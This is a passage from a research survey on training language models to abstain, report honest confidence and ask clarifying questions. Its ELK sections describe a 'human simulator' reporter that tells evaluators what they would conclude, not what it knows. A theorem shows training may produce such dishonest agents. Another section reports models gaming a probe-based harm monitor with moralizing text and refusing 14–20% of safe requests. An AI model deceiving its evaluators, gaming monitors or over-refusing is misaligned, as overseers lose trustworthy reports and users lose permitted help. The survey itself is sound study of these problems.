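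Park and colleagues also taught the smallest model facts about invented events, which it couldn't recognize from pre-training, and then trained it with the joint reward on ordinary trivia. On the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model draws on its own knowledge. Their other figures weaken this evidence. After training, the model's report matched its correctness on 49.0% of questions, almost exactly the share it answered wrongly (48.9%). Together with the d′ value, this implies that it reported "no" for nearly every question, so the improvement rests on very few "yes" reports.

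### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. The model always answers, a separate scorer estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the system shows "I don't know" unless the estimate exceeds t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this filter with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, scoring both by correctness minus t.

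For reinforcement learning, they used 504 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, with a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90 stated in the prompt. The model wrote eight replies each time it saw a question, and training compared each reply's reward with the average for the other replies in its group. There were four versions, each run three times with different random seeds:

- A: two groups of four replies, and the same threshold every time a question appears.
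- B: one group of eight replies, and the same threshold every time.
- C: one group of eight replies, and each question appears with all three thresholds.
- D: like C, but the reward always uses t = 0.75, whatever the prompt states.

To build the filter, they sampled four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from the original model. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to predict from the question and the answer whether the answer was right, and calibrated it on 500 other questions. A simpler filter used the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions.

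The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not used in the reinforcement learning. They covered 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table gives results over both thresholds, and "error" is the share of given answers that were wrong.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: error | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: error | NQ-Open: score |
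|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Version A | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| Version B | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
| Version C | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Version D | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
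| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors in all three runs. At the 0.65 threshold, both filters answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16% instead of 23%. At the 0.85 threshold, the simple filter showed only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 21% of the questions with an error rate of 11%. When Terven and colleagues used the same labels only to rescale P(True), the result barely changed, so the selector's advantage didn't come just from having more labels. The selector had learned to rank answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78.

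Three changes to reinforcement learning (larger groups, varied thresholds and a reward that matched the stated threshold) each raised the average TriviaQA score, but none did so in all three runs. Matching the reward to the threshold (the comparison between C and D) changed the score by +0.051, +0.075 and −0.019. The threshold in the prompt also had little effect on how often the models answered. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 points in version C and by 2.2 points in version D, whose reward had never depended on it. Wu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they stated t in the prompt.

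Part of the difficulty may come from comparing replies with each other. Suppose all eight replies are answers, some right and some wrong. With t = 0.75, right answers score 0.25 and wrong ones −0.75. With t = 0.90, they score 0.10 and −0.90. The difference is 1 point in both cases, so the threshold has no effect after the comparison. The model learns how an error scores relative to abstaining only if at least one reply in the group abstains. The "abstention trap" in *KARL* is the opposite case, where every reply abstains. Terven and colleagues don't establish that this caused the differences between their runs.

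Penalizing errors helped, even though the finer adjustments didn't. All four versions scored far above the untrained model. In an earlier experiment with Qwen3-14B, the same team compared a reward that penalized errors with one for accuracy alone. With the penalty, the model scored 0.17 higher on TriviaQA and 0.31 higher on NQ-Open, which supports Kalai and colleagues' account of what models learn from accuracy scores.

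The comparison between the two approaches isn't fair, because the selector learned from about four times as many questions. Other training setups may also do better. TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2026, gives fixed rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. It uses a model to judge correctness, whereas Terven and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer. TruthRL's fixed rewards train for only one threshold, so a developer who wants a different one has to train again.

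With a filter, the developer can change the threshold at any time. Training is also faster, with the three selector runs taking 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement learning runs. But the system has to score every answer before showing it, whereas a model trained to abstain needs no extra step. Wu and colleagues' more successful method combines the two approaches. Training improves the model's stated confidence, and a program outside the model applies the threshold.

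On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero, so a system that never answered would have done better. A filter earns a positive score only if the fraction of its answers that are correct exceeds the threshold t. The selector's answers were correct 54% of the time at a threshold of 0.65 and 66% of the time at 0.85. It was trained and calibrated on TriviaQA, and its probabilities were too high for NQ-Open's questions. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall. A review of 150 replies from both datasets found 40 correct replies that exact match had marked wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to distinguish it from always abstaining.

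### Filters with statistical guarantees

Calibrating a filter on 500 questions gives no guarantee about its errors on new ones. Conformal abstention does, under certain conditions. The developer first chooses α, the largest acceptable probability that a question gets a wrong answer. The developer then runs the filter on n questions with known answers and, in the usual version, picks the lowest threshold that satisfies:

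(wrong answers shown + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 500 calibration questions and α at 5%, the filter may show up to 24 wrong answers on those questions. The probability that a new question gets a wrong answer is then at most 5%, averaged over the random choice of calibration questions. This holds for any scorer, because a bad one only raises the threshold and makes the system answer less often.

The guarantee applies to the error rate across all questions, including those the system declines. Terven and colleagues point out that this differs from the error rate among the answers users see. Their simple filter wrongly answered fewer than 5% of all TriviaQA questions, but it showed so few answers that 23% of them were wrong.

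The guarantee also requires new questions to come from the same source as the calibration questions, so calibrating on trivia doesn't guarantee the error rate on search engine queries. The simple filter gave wrong answers to under 5% of questions on TriviaQA, but with the same calibration it gave wrong answers to 6.8% on NQ-Open, a set of search queries.

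## Training honest reports that the trainer cannot check

Penalties, filters and statistical guarantees all depend on someone who can grade some of the answers. Developers may also want reports on questions that nobody can grade, such as whether a program contains a flaw too subtle for its reviewers to find. Honesty matters most on these questions, because the model may have information that its developers lack. Developers can't directly reward honesty there, so they have to train the model on questions that people can check and hope that it stays honest on the others.

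Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They ask how to train a model to report what it knows when its trainers can't always tell whether its reports are right.

### Two reporters that earn the same reward

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators in which an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor uses the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good to them. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and their predicted videos would look just as good.

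To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has taken it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

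Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The "direct translator" puts into words what the predictor has inferred about the room. The "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
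| A thief takes it in plain view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can't include correct labels for undetectable tampering, the only case in which the two reporters differ. The direct translator's answers depend on the model's epistemic state, as a state-dependent target requires, whereas the human simulator's answers depend on the evaluators' epistemic state. If the evaluators mislabel some of the training data, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces their mistakes.

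Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to translate it. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail. Their counterexamples therefore don't show how often a strategy would fail in practice.

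Better training data doesn't meet this standard. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would make mistakes on this data. But a reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of would make none, and would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

AI assistants could teach people more of what the predictor knows, but explaining knowledge may take far more computation than acquiring it. Christiano and colleagues compare predicting how a protein folds with explaining why it folds that way. People could instead adopt the predictor's whole model of the world, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case they couldn't use it to label answers.

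Other proposals penalize properties that a human simulator is likely to have. A human simulator needs only the predicted video and the actions, so it would work equally well with a different predictor, whereas a direct translator has to fit one particular predictor. A developer could therefore penalize reporters that work with many predictors. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of proposals, describes how a human simulator could escape this penalty by testing whether the predictor works as expected and behaving inconsistently if it doesn't.

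*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a more recent attempt. The developer trains the model under oversight that ranges from poor to good, and includes the quality of the oversight in the model's input. After training, the developer asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. No ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the result depends on how the model extrapolates from imperfect ones.

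### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. Chance variables represent the environment, decision variables represent the agent's choices, and utility variables represent what training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

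In their main example, an AI weather reporter receives three measurements and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements:

- Sunshine (Y) → temperature, rainfall and wind speed (M₁, M₂, M₃)
- Measurements and question (Q) → answer (D)
- Measurements, question and answer → reward (U)

A variable is observable for a decision if an arrow leads from it to that decision, and latent otherwise. The agent observes the temperature but not sunshine, which is latent for it, though it may be able to infer sunshine from the measurements. Sunshine is also latent for the developers, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine (Y) to the reward (U), and the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

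Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Galle identified it through a telescope. In the diagram's terms, the telescope added an arrow from the planet to his decision. In eliciting latent knowledge, "latent" means latent for the people asking the questions. The agent may observe the variable directly, or it may infer it better than they can from the same information. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive laser scanner readings that only the drone can interpret.

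The theorem concerns robustly capable agents, which Friedl and colleagues define as agents that behave optimally under every change in the environment. Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If the reward depends on the actual wind, which the developers check at another station, a robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its other information.

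Honesty, in contrast, depends on the agent's beliefs, since an honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable. The developers can't reward honesty directly, because they observe neither the sunshine nor the agent's beliefs. They can only reward agreement with an evaluator. Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer equals E and 0 otherwise. An agent that always answers E is an "evaluation simulator", which generalizes the human simulator to any kind of evaluator.

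Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the evaluators count every dry day as sunny, and the agent can tell from the temperature that some dry days were overcast. Answering "sunny" on those days earns the reward, so a capable agent gives that answer and is dishonest. Random mistakes do less harm, because an agent that can't predict them may still earn the most by giving its best guess.

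The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The proof has five steps:

1. Compare two goals, giving the answer that is most probably true and giving the answer that the evaluator would give.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behavior is optimal for both goals there.
3. Imagine an agent that pursues agreement with the evaluator and does so optimally everywhere. Its behavior in training is also optimal for the goal of truth, so feedback gives the developers no reason to change it.
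4. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. The agent gives the evaluator's answer, although it believes a different one.
5. If a training strategy is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally in training, it may produce this agent.

So no strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The argument applies beyond honesty, to any two goals that require the same behavior in training and different behavior elsewhere, and Friedl and colleagues prove it in that general form first.

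### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem shows that training may produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely this is. A strategy is "indifferent" if, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. If reporting a belief is simpler than predicting an evaluator's verdict, most training runs might produce honest agents. But language models learn in pre-training to predict what people would write, so predicting the verdict might be easier, and most runs might produce dishonest agents. Researchers would have to settle this by experiment.

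The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. It therefore doesn't cover a predictor that has no concept of a diamond, for which it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Dropping the assumption would make the problem harder.

The theorem also applies to the confidence-based rewards of the previous section. A reward based on the Brier score makes honest confidence optimal on graded questions, but it doesn't determine what the model will do when its answers aren't graded. Likewise, a developer who fine-tunes a model to admit known mistakes relies on this honesty generalizing to mistakes that nobody has found.

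The theorem does not cover strategies that use more than behavior. For future work, Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals. Prasad and Watts's team at Goodfire, an interpretability company, had trained a model this way a few months earlier.

### Rewards from internal activations

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, introduced RLFR, short for reinforcement learning from feature rewards. They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, using about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. The method uses four probes in four steps:

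1. Locate: a probe marks each passage of the reply that makes a checkable claim.
2. Classify: another probe estimates the probability that the claim is false or unsupported.
3. Intervene: if this probability is high, the model considers the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. Score: one probe grades retractions and another grades corrections, by estimating the probability that the response has properly dealt with the error.

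Suppose the model writes that Galle found Neptune from the Paris Observatory. If the classification probe flags "Paris", the model might correct it to "Berlin" or say it isn't sure which observatory it was. The scoring probe then grades that response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The scoring probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the response, not from the model in training. The original model also rates whether the response is legible and on topic, and the probe score is multiplied by these ratings.

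Good retractions are easier to learn than good corrections, so Prasad and colleagues added a constraint that pushes the model toward 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. The model's knowledge can affect which claims it corrects, but the developers set the ratio in advance, and it would be the same for a model that knew much less.

### What the 58% reduction consists of

The complete system produced 58% fewer false or unsupported claims than the original model. It consists of the trained model, the probes that monitor its replies and a selection step. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 candidate responses. The system takes the most common choice of action, then picks the response that the scoring probe rates highest. It inserts that response into the reply, and the model continues writing from there.

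| Source of the reduction | Percentage points | Needs the monitoring probes? |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors in ordinary replies | 10 | No |
| Inserted responses make the rest of the reply more accurate | 35 | Yes |
| Inserted responses fix or retract errors | 13 | Yes |

Only the first 10 points would remain if a developer deployed the trained model alone. The largest part comes from the corrections in the model's own reply, which make it more careful about later claims. This effect doesn't require training. When Prasad and colleagues kept the responses out of the reply, the total reduction was 31%. The original, untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the monitoring probes and inserted responses.

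The 10-point improvement seems real, though small. The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per reply, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it does not seem to have reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Its scores on standard tests also barely changed, apart from a drop of 2 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

The monitoring probes flagged only 56% of the trained model's false or unsupported claims, and about 85% of the claims they flagged were errors. Of the errors they caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. It therefore corrected or retracted about a third of all its errors.

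The probes nevertheless extracted more information from the model than asking it did. In a separate test, Prasad and colleagues had the untrained model write 256 responses to each error and compared two ways of picking the best one. The share of errors dealt with was nearly 15 percentage points higher when they picked by probe score than when they picked by the model's own ratings from 1 to 10. This agrees with the evidence for hidden knowledge from Gekhman and colleagues.

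The probes were trained to predict the verdicts of a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracted the claims, searched the web to check them and graded the responses. Prasad and colleagues spent roughly $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000. Gemini also graded the final results. Prasad and colleagues audited its verdicts by hand, but any remaining systematic errors would affect both the rewards and the measured improvement.

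### Fine-tuning on claims that a probe accepts

A developer can also use probes to choose the training data. Newman and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, with a method they call Epistemic Training. A model writes ten replies to each prompt, such as a request for a biography. Another model splits the replies into single claims, and a probe on the first model's activations predicts which claims are true. The accepted claims are merged back into running text and used as training targets. If the probe accepts no claims, the target is a refusal.

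This resembles Evidence Rewrite, a method from Becker and colleagues that keeps a model's claim only if Wikipedia supports it. Newman and colleagues compared a probe with this kind of external check, on both the model's own text and Wikipedia text. They kept the number of claims per training example equal across the filters. The table shows the share of claims in new biographies that Wikipedia supported.

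| Source of training text | Filter | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 42.6% | – |
| Model's own replies | Random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own replies | External check | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own replies | Probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

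(The missing value is for Llama-2, whose probe rejected every claim from Wikipedia.)

The models did better after training on their own claims than on Wikipedia's, although Wikipedia's were more often true. Newman and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar facts in the Wikipedia text, which fits the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. More surprisingly, the probe gave better results than the external check, even though it was trained on that check's verdicts on biographies of other people and more false claims got past it into the training data. It did better in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. The subjects included film and book plots and medical terms as well as biographies.

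One explanation is that the probe keeps the claims the model knows best, and another is that it tends to keep vague ones. Among about 100 biography claims on which the two filters disagreed, those that only the probe accepted tended to be less detailed. "Galle was an astronomer" is easier to get right than the dates of his appointments, so a model that learns to write vaguer claims will have a higher share of supported claims. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

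Much of the total improvement also came from writing less. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 11, and the share of requests it refused rose from 1% to 29%. Keeping claims at random produced similarly short biographies and raised the share of supported claims from 29.6% to 53.4%. The external check added another 16 points and the probe 7 more.

Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. When Mistral was trained on plots alone, 68.6% of its claims in biographies were supported, though it refused 45% of the requests. When it was trained on medical terms, 56.8% were supported. These results are encouraging for developers who have reference texts on only some subjects, but people could have checked the claims in all three subjects.

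### When nobody can supply the labels

RLFR and Epistemic Training both begin with a checker with access to the facts, so the original problem remains where no such checker exists. A probe trained on a grader's verdicts may respond to what the model believes, or to what the model expects graders to accept. These are the same for the location of an observatory but would differ for a SmartVault plan that fools every human observer, and the developer would have no labels for such plans.

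Prasad and colleagues argue that a probe generalizes better than a more powerful grader because it is too simple to compute much itself and has to use concepts that the model already represents. A simple probe couldn't simulate a grader from scratch, but if the model's activations already contain a prediction of what people would accept, the probe could use that. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier work that finds truth-related directions in a model's activations without labels. Someone still has to establish that such a direction reflects the model's beliefs and not common opinion.

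Optimizing a model against a reading of its internals can also make the reading less reliable, because training may change the activations without changing the behavior the developer cares about. RLFR's frozen copy is meant to prevent this, since the model in training can change the copy's activations only by writing different text. When Prasad and colleagues tested the scoring probes on the trained model's own activations, the system fixed and retracted errors at almost the same rates.

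Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such safeguards on a different concept, harmful content, in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They used a probe to train two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to avoid harmful answers. When training could lower the probe's score by adjusting the activations directly, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the score served only as a reward for the text, the AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. A reward from a frozen copy of the model preserved the original probe about as well as one from the changing model, so most of the protection came from blocking the direct adjustment.

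A model can still find text that scores well for the wrong reasons when the reader is frozen. In longer runs with a frozen copy, the models began writing long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Even the best versions from shorter runs refused 14–20% of safe requests, so developers also have to check the text itself.

Developers can detect a degraded probe by testing it on labeled examples held out of training, and they can often repair it. In the models whose original probe had failed, Fel and colleagues fitted a new one that reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. Both the test and the repair require labels, which developers can get for biographies and harmful requests but not for a plan that no person understands.

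## Asking clarifying questions

In the training described so far, each question has one right answer, which the model either knows or doesn't. "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has two right answers, because Sterling Holloway voiced it in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that knows only one of the films sees no ambiguity to ask about, as with the towns named Springfield. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a measure of ambiguity that depends on the model.

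### World ambiguity and model ambiguity

Tang and colleagues define two sets of answers to a question x:

- W(x): every answer that is correct under some reasonable reading of x.
- M(x): the answers in W(x) that a particular model can produce.

World ambiguity is the number of answers in W(x), and model ambiguity is the number in M(x). For the snake question, W(x) has two members whichever model receives it, while M(x) may have two, one or none. The size of M(x) sets the target, so the model should abstain if M(x) is empty, answer if it has one member and ask a clarifying question if it has more. This rule distinguishes a gap in the model's knowledge from an unclear question, which semantic entropy can't do.

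To estimate M(x), Tang and colleagues use an algorithm called CircleClar, which needs only the model's text output:

1. Ask the model six times to list all plausible answers, and merge those with the same meaning.
2. For each listed answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer is correct. For Holloway, it might write "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film *The Jungle Book*?"
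3. Have the model answer the rewritten question ten times.
4. Keep the listed answer if it is the most common reply and appears at least six times.

The procedure will probably reject an answer that the model made up on the spot, because the model won't give that answer again when asked the rewritten question, but it will accept a false answer that the model gives consistently. With three listed answers, the procedure takes 39 replies, plus the comparisons of meaning.

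Tang and colleagues tested four models on AmbigQA, a set of real search queries for which annotators wrote the possible readings and their answers. Some annotations are incomplete or wrong, so the researchers also prepared a corrected set of 100 questions. On the corrected set, CircleClar recovered GPT-5.4-mini's answer sets with an average F1 of 74, compared with 64 for the best alternative. But for the stronger GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 69, compared with 78 for the best alternative. Stronger models list fewer false answers, so CircleClar's check has fewer to remove. CircleClar also can't recover an answer the model never listed.

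CircleClar also did best in most tests of choosing between answering, asking and abstaining. Putting the rule in the prompt gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when ambiguity prevents an answer. But the comparison somewhat favors CircleClar, because Tang and colleagues used the same re-answering test to determine the correct choices. They gave each model the annotators' rewritten questions and counted an answer as available if it appeared in at least nine of ten replies.

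### When a question is worth its cost

Counting answers leaves out how likely each reading is and how much trouble a question causes. Suppose a model can answer correctly about either film and assigns a 60% probability to the user meaning the 1967 one. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and asking a clarifying question deducts 0.1 points.

- Answer at once: 0.6
- Ask, then answer: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

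Asking raises the chance of a right answer by 0.4 and costs 0.1, so the model should ask. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, asking gains only 0.05 and the model should answer at once. Writing p for the probability of the likeliest reading and c for the cost of a question, the model should ask if:

1 − p > c

Higher stakes make asking worthwhile more often. If a wrong answer loses L points instead of scoring 0, the left side becomes (1 − p)(1 + L). An agent that would lose 9 points by booking the wrong flight should ask even at 95% confidence, because the expected gain from asking is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

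So far, the model can answer under either reading. More generally, let pᵢ be the probability of reading i and aᵢ the model's chance of answering correctly once it knows that the user means reading i. If wrong answers score 0, the model should ask if:

Σ pᵢaᵢ − max pᵢaᵢ > c

For a model that knows only the 1967 film, both terms are 0.6, so asking gains nothing. Under this scoring, the calculation matches Tang and colleagues' rule that a model with one available answer should give it.

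This is a case of the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. A fact is worth asking for only if it could change the decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this rule by having an assistant ask only if the estimated value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting now. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such a calculation with fixed confidence thresholds, which developers have to tune for each task. Across four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, the calculation matched or beat the best tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high.

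Estimating the probabilities and values is the hard part. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids estimating them in its tests by using optimization problems, where a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

A developer can also let a model learn the rule from rewards. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a shopping game in which a model has to work out which item a customer means. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong one deducts 1, and each question deducts 0.1. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 52% of the cases that didn't need one and in only 26% of those that did. Many of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart. It averaged 0.49 points, less than the 0.58 it would have scored by never asking.

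The BACE method leaves the question-writing model frozen and trains a small chooser to pick between a proposed question and a proposed answer. The chooser's input includes a list of the items that the customer's replies haven't ruled out. After training, over 99% of its decisions followed one rule, to ask while more than one item remained. With two equally likely items, a guess averages 0 points, while a question that identifies the right one leads to 0.9. BACE averaged 0.940 points, but its frozen model had already reached 0.938 by imitating an oracle that knew the right item. The game supplies the list of possible items, so the model doesn't have to generate the alternatives.

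### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognized about 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but no model sought clarification on more than about 5% of them when the questions were simply asked.

A model can therefore have information about an ambiguity without acting on it. But the gap may be smaller than it appears from these figures, because several models also labeled more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that labels most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can't distinguish them from clear ones.

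Adding relevant Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy on the ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% but made clarifying questions even rarer. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable, instead of using them to find other interpretations of it.

These were mostly older models, but newer ones also seldom ask. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model must pick it out from 24. As the descriptions became vaguer, the models reported more uncertainty about which piece the person meant, and their error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Yet GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on only 3.5–16.7% of instructions.

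### Training on the ambiguity a model perceives

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, were early to train a model on what it finds ambiguous itself. Their method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), has four stages:

1. Collect the training questions that the model handles wrongly, including ambiguous ones that it answers without asking.
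2. Have the model make each question more specific. For example, it expanded "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. Measure how much this reduces the model's uncertainty.
3. If the reduction exceeds a threshold, make the target a clarifying question, such as which edition the user means.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples and an equal number of questions that it already handles correctly.

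The measure in stage 2 is:

InfoGain = H(original question) − H(specific question)

H is the average entropy of the model's predictions for each word or word fragment of the question. H should fall when the model adds relevant details from its stored knowledge, and stay about the same when it has none to add or the question was already clear. The measure is indirect, because adding easily predicted words can also lower the average.

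To test the selection, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on different but equally large sets of ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, keeping the other training examples fixed. The table shows F1 for detecting ambiguous questions in two other datasets, one of questions whose answers depend on the place and one of trivia questions that GPT-4o had made ambiguous.

| Questions that the model learned to ask about | Place-dependent questions | Trivia |
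|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous according to annotators, lowest InfoGain | 35.0 | 70.3 |
| Ambiguous according to annotators, chosen at random | 39.3 | 72.1 |
| Ambiguous according to annotators, highest InfoGain | 41.0 | 74.0 |
| InfoGain above the threshold, whatever the annotators' label | 43.1 | 75.7 |

Training helped least when annotators found an ambiguity that the model apparently didn't detect. The labels were correct in those cases, but the model had little basis for learning when to apply them. APA also outperformed training on the full dataset, though it used less than a third as many examples. On the trivia questions, training on the full dataset gave an F1 of 71.3 for detecting ambiguity and 58.1 for answering clear questions, while APA with stock clarifying questions scored 75.5 and 63.0.

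### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

When developers collect human preferences for training, raters usually compare single replies, so a clarifying question can look worse than a complete answer based on a guess. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) score a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. For the snake question, one simulated user would want Holloway and another Johansson. Each replies to the model's question, and the model then answers. The score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Asking "Which film do you mean?" can satisfy both users, while answering at once satisfies at most one. If the scores are equal, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages unnecessary questions.

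The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to prefer the higher-scoring questions, then tested them on AmbigQA. Their F1 was 33–37, compared with 28–31 for models trained on the scores of an ordinary single-reply reward model. Asking also helped on questions with only one reading, where Llama 2's F1 was 25 when it answered directly and 38 when it asked first, so not all of the benefit came from resolving ambiguity. The simulated user knew the target answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, the remaining ones probably gave hints.

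Zhang and colleagues also suspected that models and people find different questions ambiguous. They wrote training questions from two sources, annotators' answers and answers sampled from Llama 2. The sampled answers led to better results than the annotators' answers for all three models, by 2.4 points for Llama 2, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Gemma. This fits the idea that targets should match the model, although combining both sources worked best.

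A further version could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, its choices agreed with the annotators' ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, barely more than random choices (52.1%). It did better by a standard under which it should answer directly only if the question was clear and its own answer would be right. Its choices met this standard 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random ones.

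### Rewards for information gained

The simulated conversations show whether the final answer was right, but not how much each question helped. In Li, Wu and Meng (2026), *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a method called CIGAsk rewards each question by its information gain. If y* is the correct answer, the gain is:

IG = log P(y*, given the user's reply) − log P(y*, without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies the probability of the right answer before and after the user's reply. Suppose a financial table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user doesn't specify a year. If the model asks which year and the reply raises the probability of the right figure from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" may only prompt the user to repeat the original question, in which case the gain is almost zero.

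This reward can't teach a model to start asking, because it scores only the questions the model already asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus based on annotators' labels. The model gains 0.3 for asking when a question is ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for not asking when it is ambiguous or for asking when it is clear. CIGAsk therefore bases the target for what to ask on the information in a model, but bases the target for when to ask on the input.

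Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a dataset of questions about financial tables, with GPT-4o simulating the user. The table shows the effect of adding each reward to the basic reward for a correct final answer. Each row comes from a single training run.

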